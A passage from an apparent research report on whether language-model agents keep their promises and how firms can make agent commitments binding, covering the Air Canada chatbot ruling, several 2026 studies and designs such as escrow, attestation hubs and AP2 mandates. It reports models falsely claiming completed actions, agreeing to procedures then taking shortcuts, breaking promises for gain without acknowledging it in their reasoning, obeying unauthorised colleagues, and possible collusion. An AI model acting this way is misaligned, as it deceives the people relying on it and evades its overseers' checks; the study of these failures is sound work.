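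The firm therefore needs rules for what its agent may agree to as well as what it may pay. One rule could cap the total of all open commitments. The cap is hard to enforce if the agent can accept offers in any wording, because the check has to recognise an acceptance in free text. The firm could instead give the agent a separate tool for accepting offers, with fields for the supplier, amount and date, and agree with its suppliers that no other message counts as acceptance. Ordinary code could then check the fields before the message goes out.

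### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A company may have to pay for what its software tells a customer even if the software has made no contract. An example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on which the airline ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for a total of 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied within the 90 days. Air Canada refused, though one of its representatives later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

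The tribunal decided the case on negligent misrepresentation, a tort (a civil wrong that does not depend on a contract). Moffatt had to prove five things:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It made the statement negligently.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.
- That reliance caused a loss.

The tribunal found all five. It held that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care as a customer, and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the website was more reliable than another, and did not have to check the chatbot's answer against the linked page.

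Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took the airline to be claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

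The airline also relied on its contract terms but did not submit them, so the tribunal rejected that defence as unproven. It ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and the reduced fare. Moffatt therefore received the same damages as if the chatbot's statement had been a binding promise, but the tribunal did not find that it was one.

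Singh's later work distinguishes practical commitments, which concern what the debtor will do, from dialectical commitments, in which a speaker vouches for a claim. The ruling fits the dialectical kind, because the tribunal held the airline responsible for the accuracy of its chatbot's description of the refund procedure. The case does not settle whether an agent that accepts an offer binds its operator in contract.

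Lawyers have read the decision cautiously. In *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024), Barry Sookman calls it an incremental development of law that had so far dealt with pre-programmed tools. Hedley's message to a legal discussion list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), describes it as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Neither side had a lawyer before the tribunal, and an employee represented Air Canada. The airline gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so the ruling does not specifically address language models.

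The legal ground still affects how a firm with a payments agent could defend itself. If the agent falsely tells a supplier that a payment has gone out, and the supplier ships its next order relying on that message, the supplier might have a claim for misrepresentation under similar law, even if the agent had no authority to make contracts. Because the claim requires negligence, the firm's defence would depend on the care it took to make such messages accurate, for instance by checking each one against the bank's records before sending it.

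## Whether language model agents keep their word

When a payments agent tells a supplier "we will pay within 30 days", its promise can fail in four ways:

- The agent could never have kept it, for example because nothing in its software will run on day 30.
- The agent could have kept it but took no step to do so. It had a tool for scheduling payments and didn't use it.
- The agent breaks it for gain, perhaps by spending the money on another supplier's early-payment discount.
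- The agent drops it because someone with no right to release the firm told it to.

A penalty might discourage an agent from breaking a promise for gain, but it won't deter an agent that will not be running when the payment is due. Four studies from 2026 measured these failures in language models.

### Promises the agent cannot keep

A chatbot that replies "I'll remind you tomorrow" will usually do nothing tomorrow, because it runs only when the user writes to it. Tang and colleagues call a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or surrounding software could carry it out. An agent may promise an email when it has no email tool, promise to act at a time when it won't be running, or promise that a colleague will call back when it has no way to ask one. The last case also breaks Burgess's rule that an agent can promise only its own behaviour. Anyone who has the reply and the list of tools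 can spot an empty promise without waiting to see whether it is kept.

To measure how often this happens, Tang and colleagues assembled 293 requests that invite a promise, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." They gave these to four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They tested five setups. One had no tools, and one had basic tools such as a clock and a calculator. The other three each added one feature to the basic tools: a scheduler, a memory that carries over between conversations, or a way to pass tasks to human staff. In half the runs, the prompt also described what the agent could do after the conversation.

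With no tools and no such description, the models failed in 45.9% of responses. They made an empty promise in 37.2% of responses and a false claim, such as "Done! I've set a reminder", in 8.7%. Qwen3.5 9B had the lowest failure rate, at 35.5%, and Ministral 3 14B the highest, at 59.7%. In 41.2% of responses, the models correctly declined or told the user how to get the result without the model's help.

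These figures are for a general assistant. When the models played a customer support agent, they failed less often (30.6%), but promises on behalf of colleagues rose from 1.3% to 27.3% of their promises about later action.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of responses under the same conditions as the general assistant. None of its 5,860 responses across all setups contained a false claim that an action had been completed. The study also used Sol to judge every response, including its own, so lenient marking could account for some of the gap.

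Tang and colleagues compared the automatic verdicts with human ones. Two people labelled 300 responses between them without seeing the verdicts. On the 100 that both labelled, they agreed with a κ of 0.94 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance). The automatic checker gave the same label as the humans 77% of the time, with a κ of 0.70. It caught 92% of the failures that the humans found, but the humans agreed with only 69% of the failures it reported. Even after discounting the disputed reports and adding nothing for missed failures, Tang and colleagues put the failure rate at 31.5% or more.

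The choice of requests affects the rate more. About half of the requests came from templates the researchers wrote, and the models failed on 51.7% of those, compared with 26.2% of the requests adapted from voice-assistant commands and 12.0% of those from customer support. No request from two large collections of real chatbot conversations passed the researchers' review, because people had rarely asked those chatbots to do anything later. In one of the collections, from 2023 and 2024, Tang and colleagues estimate about 0.4 empty promises per 1,000 replies. The 45.9% rate therefore applies when someone asks a small model to do something later. Users make such requests more often now that companies sell assistants as agents.

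### What three remedies gain and cost

Tang and colleagues also counted needless refusals, in which a model declined something it could have done, because a model can avoid empty promises by refusing everything. They tested three remedies on the open models. The first added facts about the agent's situation to the prompt, such as "You run only when the user sends a message." The second added instructions to call the right tool immediately or say that the task was impossible. The third ran the automatic checker on each finished reply and had the model rewrite any reply that failed.

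| | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Needless refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 45.9% | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Facts in the prompt | −20.9 points | −0.1 points | +1.9 points |
| Instructions in the prompt | −40.6 points | −4.4 points | +8.8 points |
| Checking and rewriting | −42.5 points | −12.5 points | +0.8 points |

Without tools, the models could not fulfil any of the requests, so no refusal was needless. Once they had a scheduler, the facts had almost no effect on failures, and the instructions led some models to decline reminders they could have set. Rewriting did best, though it raised needless refusals by 5.0 points when the agent had a memory tool. Its results may also be overstated, because the same checker chose which replies to rewrite and scored the new versions, so it would miss the same kinds of failure both times.

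Rewriting an agent's message also doesn't change what the agent does. A rewrite can change "I'll pay on the 30th" to "I haven't scheduled this payment", which stops the supplier from relying on a false promise, but somebody still has to schedule the payment.

### Agreeing to do something and not doing it

Tang and colleagues call a promise unanchored if the agent has a tool it could use to keep the promise but ends its turn without calling it. When a scheduler was available, 7.6% of the open models' promises that needed a tool call were unanchored, compared with 1.2% of Sol's. These figures exclude replies that mainly asked the user for a missing detail, such as the time of a reminder. The test checked only whether the agent had called a suitable tool, so a payments agent that scheduled a transfer for the wrong day, or to a fraudster's account, would have passed.

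An agent can also agree to a way of working and ignore it moments later. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) compared what models said about their work with the logs of their tool calls. In the main experiment, six models were told to check 50 files by opening them one at a time, but they also had a tool that processed files in batches. The models followed the procedure in none of the 60 sessions in the default condition, although they agreed to it at least 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten of its sessions and then took the shortcut each time.

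The zero compliance rate is weaker evidence against the models than it appears. Shin gives the wording of the default condition only as "check these files", so it is unclear how firmly the prompt required individual reading. When told not to read in batches, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini complied every time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 93% of the time and Mistral Small 90%, but Llama 3.3 complied only 10% of the time and GPT-4o never did. In a further test with the default wording, a single correction during the session fixed the behaviour in all 30 sessions. Taking away the batch tools raised compliance from zero to 74.7%.

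Compliance also depended on the task. The models recorded a reason for each decision, as instructed, in 97% of sessions, but masked personal data before analysing it in only 4%, although no tool offered a shortcut. Shin attributes this gap to training that rewards text people like and ignores tool calls. Written reasons improve the text, whereas masking data first is extra work that the reader never sees. The results fit this explanation, but Shin did not compare these six models with versions trained differently. The paper also presents a proof that such gaps are inevitable, but it applies only to training that scores text alone, and developers can reward actions too.

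The replies were little help in finding out what had happened. Nine people read only the text of the sessions, and a majority of them recognised none of the 15 in which the agent had followed the procedure. So if the payments agent reports that it compared every account number with the supplier records, the firm should look for those comparisons in the log.

### Promises broken for gain

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six one-round games with fixed payoffs. The researchers told each model what move it had publicly announced and what the other players had announced. The model then chose its actual move in private, with no penalty for breaking its announcement.

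The public goods game shows the temptation. In the three-player version, each player has five tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pool. The pool grows by half, and the players split it equally. A player who contributes *a* tokens when the total contribution is *T* ends up with

5 − *a* + 1.5*T*/3 = 5 − *a* + 0.5*T*.

Each token a player contributes therefore returns only half a token to that player. Suppose all three have announced that they will contribute everything, and the other two do so.

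| The agent's choice | Agent ends with | Each other player ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributes 5, as announced | 7.5 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| Contributes nothing | 10 | 5 | 20 |

If the agent breaks its promise, it gains 2.5 tokens and each of the others loses 2.5. In this version of the game, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B each deviated from their announcements in 83% of scenarios. A player that ignored the announcements and always contributed nothing would deviate just as often, since it would keep its word only after announcing zero, one of six possible announcements. Qwen3-30B never deviated in this game.

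Across all the games, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios on average, from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Not all of these were betrayals. In a three-player fishing game, everyone gets nothing if the total catch exceeds nine fish. If the agent has announced that it will catch two and the others have announced four each, keeping its word leaves everyone with nothing, while catching only one lets all three keep their fish. Shi and colleagues count catching one as a broken promise too. On average, the models took 72.9% of the chances to gain without making the group worse off, and 38.4% of the chances to gain at the group's expense.

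Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 read the explanation that accompanied each of 20,428 deviations. Their counts imply that 54% of the explanations did not acknowledge departing from the announcement, and most of those never mentioned the announcement. Another 30% acknowledged the change in neutral terms, such as "reconsidering". Only 16% called it a broken promise or reasoned about it strategically, for instance by noting that nobody could enforce announcements.

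Shi and colleagues found that most deviations from promises went unacknowledged in only four of the nine models, though they conclude that most of the models break promises without acknowledging it. The unacknowledged share ranged from 21% for Qwen3-235B to 89% for GPT-5-nano. The prompt asked for brief reasoning, so if a model's reasoning doesn't mention its announcement, that is weak evidence about how it reached its decision. Still, a monitor searching the reasoning for words like "betray" would miss most of the deviations.

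The main weakness of the study is that the models never made the promises they broke. The researchers assigned every announcement so that all models would face the same temptations. A model that could choose its announcement might pick one it meant to keep, which would lower the rate of broken promises, or announce full cooperation to exploit the others, which could raise it. So it doesn't follow that a model willing to break an assigned promise would probably break its own as well, though Shi and colleagues argue that it would. And if only the debtor can create a commitment, as Singh holds, these models had no commitments to the other players.

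Still, the setup resembles how agents usually learn of their earlier promises. An agent that promised payment three weeks ago finds out by reading a record.

The prompt also told each model that its goal was to maximise its payout, and gave it no reason to value its word. High rates of deviation may therefore reflect obedience to that instruction more than a tendency to deceive. A supplier could still face broken promises, because a firm may well tell its payments agent to save as much money as possible.

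### Promises dropped on the wrong person's word

Wei and colleagues tested what an agent serving a whole team does when someone tries to cancel a promise it made to one member. In a simulated company chat, a team member asks the assistant to do something once a condition holds, such as ordering equipment when a quote arrives. The assistant promises to do it, in words the researchers wrote. Later, a message cancelling the task comes from the requester, a colleague the requester named to decide, another colleague, a manager or a bot. The researchers then check whether the assistant acts when the condition is met.

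The researchers built 1,440 such episodes, with different tasks, wordings and waiting times, and reported results for the 1,080 they had not used to tune the test. Half of the episodes included a rule in the prompt that only the person who made the request, or someone that person named, may cancel it. An agent can fail by dropping a promise that still stands or by carrying out one that the right person has cancelled. Wei and colleagues measured both failures, because an agent that never drops a promise would score perfectly on the first measure alone.

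| Model | Dropped with no cancellation | Carried out after a valid cancellation | Dropped without asking after an invalid one | The same, with the rule in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 67% | 18% | 13% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8% | 53% | 19% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 32% | 61% | 56% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 4% | 64% | 21% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36% | 21% | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 0% | 28% | 1% |

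Llama dropped promises about as often when nobody had cancelled them as when the wrong person had, so forgetting seems to explain most of its failures. All of Sol's 17% comes from one badly written task, which called for an announcement but didn't include the text, and Sol requested the text but never received it.

The two Qwen models give the clearest comparison by size. The smaller model still carried out a task in 69% of runs after the person who had requested it cancelled it directly. It typically acknowledged the cancellation, then acted when the condition came true a few messages later. The larger model never did this, but it dropped the promise in 89% of runs when an uninvolved colleague told it to. Sol did so in 83%, though it usually checked first when the message was only a hint or came from a bot. The Qwen models also ran on different servers and at different numerical precision,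 so size may not explain the whole difference. Letting the two smallest Qwen and Gemma models reason before answering likewise made them carry out fewer cancelled promises but obey the wrong people more often.

The rule in the prompt made the larger models check with the right person, but it did not stop the smaller ones from carrying out cancelled tasks. They needed a record of whether the promise still stood. When Wei and colleagues gave the agents a ledger for this, Qwen3.5-9B carried out cancelled promises in 6% of runs instead of 67%, and Gemma in 4% instead of 53%. Without the rule, though, the models recorded invalid cancellations as valid in 42% to 85% of runs. Combining the rule and the ledger worked best, raising the share of episodes that GPT-6 Luna handled correctly from 49% with the rule alone to 83%. The other four models tested this way improved by amounts small enough to be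 due to chance.

A colleague could reverse a cancellation just as easily. When the person who had asked for a task cancelled it and a colleague then said to go ahead, five of the six models acted on the colleague's word in at least 67% of runs. The sixth, Sol, did so in 8%. In the payment case, an agent that behaved like the other five might pay an invoice that the supplier had withdrawn, because someone in the office thought it was still due.

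In the test, asking the right person solved most of these problems, but that person always replied immediately and truthfully. A real supplier may take days to answer.

### How much an unenforced promise is worth

A model can avoid one kind of failure to keep its word but be prone to another, and its behavior can change with the prompt. Sol almost never promised a reminder it couldn't deliver, yet it usually dropped a promise when an uninvolved colleague told it to. Claude Sonnet 4 went from never following a procedure to always following it when the prompt changed. A supplier with good evidence that an agent avoids one kind of failure should therefore not assume that it avoids the others, or that the evidence holds under a different prompt.

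The supplier also cannot easily check whether the agent will keep its promise. The agent's list of tools would show whether it is able to pay, its log would show whether it has scheduled the payment, and its ledger would show whether it has recorded a cancellation. The firm that made the promise holds all three and can use them to catch most failures before day 30, but the supplier has only the agent's message unless the firm shares them.

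Suppose the supplier would earn 8,000 euros if the order is paid for and lose goods worth 40,000 if it isn't. It should ship on the agent's word alone only if the chance of payment is above 40,000/48,000, or about 83%. None of the four studies provides an estimate of that chance. The researchers chose situations that invite failure, and in ordinary business agents may usually have no temptation to break a promise and no colleague interfering. But the studies do show that an agent's fluent and confident promise is no reason to put the chance above 83%.

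These studies provide little evidence about the newest models. The models tested in Shin's paper and the game study all date from 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced most of them. Sol's results suggest that newer models make fewer empty promises, but one model is not enough to establish a trend, and Sol had its own weakness.

None of the researchers tested repeated dealings either. Each session was independent, so no model had a reputation to lose or a partner that might refuse to deal with it again. People often keep promises for those reasons, and agents might too if their prompts included their record and what it was worth. The tools were also simulated, so no real supplier went unpaid. No one has tested whether models take more care when real money depends on their promises.

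## Ways to make a commitment binding

A commitment device is an arrangement, made in advance, that penalizes breaking a promise or makes breaking it impossible. For example, a supplier that can't tell whether a firm's payments agent will pay on day 30 could ask the firm for a deposit, which the firm would lose if the agent didn't pay. The supplier would then have a reason, besides the agent's promise, to expect payment.

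### What costless talk can convey

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if it binds nobody and sending it does not directly change the sender's payoff. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from cheap talk when the speaker has different interests.

Suppose a seller's agent knows how long a delivery will take, while the buyer knows only that any time from 0 to 100 days is equally likely. The agent wants the buyer to plan for ten days fewer than the true figure. The buyer can't trust an exact figure, because the agent would always understate it. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the agent can credibly send at most two different messages, "under 70 days" and "over 70 days". The buyer plans for 35 days after the first and 85 after the second. When the true figure is 70, the agent wants the buyer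 to plan for 60. Plans of 35 and 85 days are both 25 days away from that, so the agent switches messages at 70. If the agent wanted the buyer to plan for 25 days fewer instead of ten, the buyer could learn nothing from any message.

A promise to pay has a similar weakness. A firm gives up nothing by making one, whether or not it intends to pay, so the supplier learns little from it.

Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), argued that a party can gain by giving up its freedom to change its mind. One of his examples is a company's "right" to be sued, which lets it borrow money and sign contracts, because few people would lend to a company they couldn't take to court. Nobody can sue a software agent, so a commitment device for agents has to put the operator's money at risk or limit what the software can do.

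### Costly breach and impossible breach

*From Promises to Contracts* (Graham, 2026), written for the venture capital firm M12, defines a contract as a promise plus a mechanism that makes deviation "either impossible or costly". It lists four requirements: the promise must be stated precisely enough to check, someone must find out whether the agent kept it, something must prevent or punish a breach, and the promiser must be unable to switch off the enforcement. Graham thinks most designers overlook the last requirement.

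One of his examples lacks the last feature. A software layer from ExtensityAI checks a language model's output against stated conditions and asks the model to try again if the output fails. When the retries run out, the layer returns the best available answer or a safe default, and the program continues. Developers can measure how often the model meets the conditions, which is useful, but nothing stops the model from breaching them.

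Schneider's analysis implies that a gateway can make it impossible to break a promise never to pay an unlisted account, but not a promise to act, such as paying by day 30. To make a promise to pay binding, the firm can give the money in advance to someone who will make the payment, or make it expensive for itself not to pay.

### Deposits, escrow and automatic contracts

A debtor can put down a deposit, which it loses if it breaks its commitment. In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's payment and releases it to the seller once an agreed condition is met. In an automatic contract, often called a smart contract, a program holds and releases the payment instead, usually on a blockchain. Graham describes an escrow service called Nava that holds an agent's funds until it has checked the proposed transaction against what the user intended.

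All of these methods need somebody to establish the facts. A program can release money without a person's approval, but it can't check whether the goods have arrived at a warehouse.

Commitments are easy to check when software can read all the relevant facts. In *GenCoord*, Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language model agents divide up work in the video game Minecraft. One agent might commit to delivering planks and the other to making a table from them. The second agent became obliged to make the table only once the system found the planks in that agent's inventory. Zhu and colleagues checked separately whether the agents had kept their commitments and whether they had completed the task, because agents can keep their commitments and still fail if the plan is wrong. They describe no penalties for breaking a commitment. The game keeps an exact count of every plank, whereas a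 buyer and a seller have no such neutral record and may each gain by misreporting a delivery.

The two parties also need someone they both trust to hold the money. Reid and colleagues distinguish shared platforms, where organisations accept common rules, from open environments with no central governing authority. A platform can hold deposits and decide disputes, but in an open environment the parties have to find someone to do both.

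### How large a deposit has to be

Let *G* be what a party gains by breaking its commitment, *q* the chance of detection and *D* the deposit. Breaking the commitment brings in *G* and costs *qD* on average, so it doesn't pay if *qD* > *G*, or

*D* > *G*/*q*.

Suppose a supplier's agent takes a prepayment of 48,000 euros and the supplier never ships the goods. The buyer will notice, but it must prove the breach to whoever holds the supplier's deposit, and the supplier may claim that the carrier lost the shipment. If the buyer has an 80% chance of proving the breach, the supplier breaks even by cheating when the deposit is 48,000/0.8 = 60,000 euros, so the buyer should ask for slightly more.

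| Chance of detection and proof | Least deposit for a 48,000 euro prepayment |
|---|---|
| 100% | 48,000 euros |
| 80% | 60,000 euros |
| 50% | 96,000 euros |
| 10% | 480,000 euros |

Only a cheat with no goods to sell gains the full 48,000 euros. A genuine supplier whose goods cost 40,000 would earn 8,000 by delivering and 48,000 by not delivering. Cheating therefore gains it only 40,000, and a deposit of 50,000 would deter it. A buyer that can't tell the two apart needs the larger deposit that would deter the cheat with no goods.

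Escrow reduces the deposit the supplier has to provide. If a third party holds the prepayment and returns it to the buyer whenever the buyer proves a breach, a supplier who cheats keeps the 48,000 euros only in the 20% of cases where the breach isn't proved. Cheating then brings in 0.2 × 48,000 = 9,600 euros on average, and a deposit of 9,600/0.8 = 12,000 euros is enough to offset that gain. The supplier still stands to lose 60,000 euros in total, but 48,000 of that is the buyer's prepayment.

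The calculation treats each deal separately. A supplier that shows the same 60,000-euro deposit to ten buyers could take ten prepayments, totaling 480,000 euros, and lose only that one deposit. The holder therefore has to lock the money to a particular order. The formula also assumes that the supplier weighs gains against losses before it acts, and it is unclear whether this happens when a language model decides.

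### Who loses the money

The deposit belongs to the operator. The agent has no money of its own, and losing the deposit does not by itself change the model. A deposit can still work if the operator responds to the risk by choosing a more reliable model, restricting the agent's tools or checking its orders.

The operator can also describe the deposit in the agent's prompt, but the model may not respond as a profit-seeking trader would. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested language models in a game where players pay individually to avert a loss to the whole group. In one version, scripted partners ensured that every contribution was wasted. The best response was to contribute nothing, but every model contributed, and two continued after the outcome was settled. These mistakes were generous, but a model that keeps paying when payment achieves nothing might also fail to adjust when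 a breach becomes expensive.

A deposit also does little to prevent unintended breaches. If a planted instruction leads the supplier's agent to accept an order the supplier can't fill, the operator may lose 60,000 euros without trying to cheat anyone. The loss gives the operator a reason to protect the agent better next time, and the buyer receives some compensation if the terms direct the deposit to the buyer.

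### Contracts between learning programs

Researchers tested contracts between software agents before most agents used language models. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) studied agents trained by reinforcement learning, meaning that they learned by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. One agent proposed a contract, and any other could veto it. If all accepted, the contract moved reward between them depending on what they did.

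The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the idea. Each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The contract in this example makes a defector pay the other player 1.5 units.

| Outcome | Rewards without the contract | Rewards with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1 each | −1 each |
| One defects | Defector 0, cooperator −3 | −1.5 each |
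| Both defect | −2 each | −2 each |

Defecting always gains one unit without the contract, but the contract makes cooperating always better by half a unit. This agrees with the deposit formula, by which any fine above 1 is enough when the gain is 1 and detection is certain. A fine of 1.5 would still work as long as the chance of detection stayed above two thirds.

Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents on five games. In one game, Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river, but cleaning earns no reward. A contract lets the apple eaters transfer some of their reward to the cleaner. In the prisoner's dilemma, contracts produced the highest possible total reward for every group size. In the harder games, standard training often chose poor contracts, so the researchers first had the agents practise under random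 ones. The agents then nearly always did at least as well in those games as a single program controlling all the agents.

They also proved that when one agent makes the only offer and has a wide enough choice of contracts, every stable outcome yields the highest possible total reward. However, the proposer can keep the whole improvement and leave the others no better off than without a contract. The guarantee no longer holds if two agents can make proposals.

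These agents could not cheat on a contract because the program that calculated their rewards applied the fine every time. As Christoffersen and colleagues put it, "there is no concept of 'breaking' a contract". The program also took the fine directly from the reward each agent learned from, whereas a company's payments agent learns nothing in this way when its operator forfeits a deposit.

### Contracts between language models

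In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language models. They tested six model setups, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in four games where individual and group interests conflict, and compared contracts with three other ways to encourage cooperation. In the contract version, each agent drafted a contract, the agents voted, and the winning draft took effect only if every agent accepted it.

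In the results below, 0% means everyone acted selfishly and 100% means everyone cooperated. The last column comes from a simulation in which users keep switching to whichever models score best.

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain achieved | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| New partners, with each partner's record | 32% | Not measured |
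| New partners, with the records of partners' partners too | 23% | Not measured |
| A mediator that acts for those who delegate to it | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Contracts did best at first and reputation did worst, even though in theory all of these arrangements can support full cooperation. Under contracts, GPT-4o achieved only 45% of the cooperative payoff, while Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning achieved 114%. A model can exceed 100% because contracts let one player collect payments from others.

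The experiment shows that these models can propose, accept and respond to binding payments. It doesn't show that they would pay if they could avoid it, because the game made the payments automatically. Tewolde and colleagues also told each model to maximise its own points, which gave it an explicit reason to take the penalty into account. Developers have since replaced most of the models.

Binding contracts can also hurt people outside them. Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents could use such mechanisms to collude. For example, two suppliers' agents could agree on a high price and a fine for undercutting it, and their customers would pay more.

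### Taking away the power to act

A firm doesn't have to rely on penalties if its agent cannot carry out a forbidden action. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, models such a system on how institutions control doctors and financial officers. In his example, a doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a verified patient record, a check for dangerous interactions and a valid licence. A different authority confirms each of these, and nobody has to inspect the doctor's reasoning.

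In his system, an agent can plan as it likes but can't carry out certain actions itself. It has to collect evidence and bring it to a program called the hub. For the 48,000-euro payment, the steps could be:

1. The agent declares its intent to pay a particular supplier 48,000 euros into a particular account. The hub issues a random identifier for this request and lists the evidence it needs.
2. The agent asks independent sources for attestations, which are signed statements that a fact holds. The warehouse attests that the goods have arrived, and the supplier attests to its own account number. Each source signs the facts together with its name, the request's identifier and an expiry time.
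3. The agent takes the attestations to the hub. The hub checks that each signature is genuine, that each attestation carries the right identifier, that none has expired and that none is missing. It then assembles the signed facts, leaving out anything the agent merely claims.
4. A fixed policy permits or denies the payment on the basis of those facts. If the facts don't satisfy it, the answer is no.
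5. If the answer is yes, the hub makes the payment itself or gives the agent a token for that action alone. It records the decision and the evidence in a log that reveals any later alteration.

The identifier prevents the agent from reusing an attestation from last month's payment. The policy still has to check that the attested account matches the one in the proposed payment, because otherwise the agent could use a genuine attestation for one account to support a payment to another.

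In the altered-invoice fraud, the agent declares a payment to the fraudster's account. The supplier attests to its real account with a signing key it registered with the firm when they first did business. The hub refuses the payment because the account numbers differ. The fraudster can forge an invoice but not the supplier's signature. If the supplier really has changed banks, it can sign the new account number, and the firm can pay at once instead of waiting 14 days. The fraud would still succeed if the fraudster stole the supplier's key or tricked the firm into registering a false one.

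Salfeld-Nebgen also lets one approved action serve as evidence for another. The firm could route every change to a supplier record through the hub and require the receipt for that change before paying a new account.

The paper offers a proof of concept and two worked examples, on medical prescribing and software deployment. It reports no field trial and no measurements of delay, cost or errors prevented. Salfeld-Nebgen sets out several limits:

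- The hub controls only the actions that somebody has classified as risky.
- The hub faithfully applies a bad policy as well as a good one.
- A fact may change after the source has signed it. A short expiry time reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.
- The declared intent may not match what the principal wants, and an agent could divide a harmful plan into steps that each qualify.
- The hub checks conditions at the moment of action, so it doesn't suit tasks in which the order of the earlier steps matters for safety.

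The arrangement also binds the agent more tightly than it binds the firm. The agent can't pay an unconfirmed account, but if the firm runs the hub, an employee can change the policy at any time. A supplier that wants to prevent the firm from breaking its promise needs somebody else to run the hub, or at least to approve changes to the policy.

### Signed payment mandates

A similar system for online shopping already has a published specification. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. The current AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two mandates, which are signed records of what an agent may do.

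| | Checkout mandate | Payment mandate |
|---|---|---|
| What it authorises | The purchase of particular goods | A payment for that purchase |
| Who checks it | The merchant | The provider of the card details, the card network where it takes part, and the merchant's payment processor |
| Limits a user can set in advance | Permitted merchants and items | Permitted payees, range of amounts, total budget, dates and cards |

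If the user is present, the merchant signs the final order, including the price. The user then reviews it on a screen that no language model controls and signs the checkout and payment mandates. Each mandate contains a hash of the merchant's order, which no longer matches if the order is changed afterwards. According to UCP (2026), the specification of a shopping protocol that can carry AP2 mandates, the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds. UCP activates the mandates only when both sides support them.

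A user who will be away signs open mandates, which include the agent's public key and limits such as one pair of shoes from either of two shops for at most 100 dollars. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs the final mandates with its own key and presents them with the open mandates.

The merchant can then verify that the user approved the order or the limits, that the agent presenting the mandates holds the named key, that the order is the one the merchant signed, and that it falls within the limits. Ordinary code must make these checks, even if the merchant otherwise uses a language model. As long as everyone performs the checks, the mandates make some breaches impossible, such as an agent with a 100-dollar limit completing a 150-dollar purchase.

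Several things remain unproven:

- The mandate may not reflect what the user wanted. AP2 leaves out how the agent works out its task, so a user who approves a badly worded limit has approved the wrong thing.
- The user may not have signed anything. In one permitted arrangement, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key, and the merchant has to trust that company's word that the user agreed.
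- The goods may never arrive. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a merchant signs an order to signal that it will fulfil it. This creates good evidence of a commitment, but no deposit backs it.
- The agent may try to use an open mandate twice. AP2 forbids this unless the earlier attempt was rejected, but it also treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the other parties need their own records of which mandates have been used.

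AP2 also doesn't specify how one agent passes a mandate to another or how to settle disputes. The signed records can show what each party agreed to, but they don't determine who bears the loss.

Mandates would give little direct protection against the altered invoice. The payment mandate includes the payee's identifier, name and sometimes website, but has no field for a bank account. This matters less for card payments, because the merchant's payment processor already has the merchant's details and the buyer never copies an account number from an invoice. But the firm pays its suppliers by bank transfer, and the AP2 documentation still lists real-time bank transfers as future work. A version for transfers would need the supplier to sign the account number as well as the price.

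### When an attester is wrong

Deposits, hubs and automatic contracts all depend on someone to report the facts. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the hub can verify who signed a statement but not whether it is true, and that a dishonest source or a stolen key defeats the check for whatever that source reports on.

His system limits the damage by dividing the facts among several sources, so a corrupt warehouse clerk can confirm a delivery that never happened but can't supply a false account number. The firm can also ask two sources about the same fact. If each wrongly confirms one fraudulent account in 100, both will wrongly confirm only one in 10,000, provided their mistakes are unrelated. Asking a second source gives no extra protection if both copy the account number from the same supplier record.

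Mistakes in the other direction penalise honest parties. Suppose whoever rules on the 60,000-euro deposit wrongly declares a breach in 5% of honest deliveries. An honest supplier then loses an average of 3,000 euros per order, out of a profit of 8,000. Once the error rate passes about 13%, the expected loss exceeds the profit, and honest suppliers are better off refusing the order. An appeal can correct some of these errors, but it delays the return of the deposit.

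### Harm that no deposit can repair

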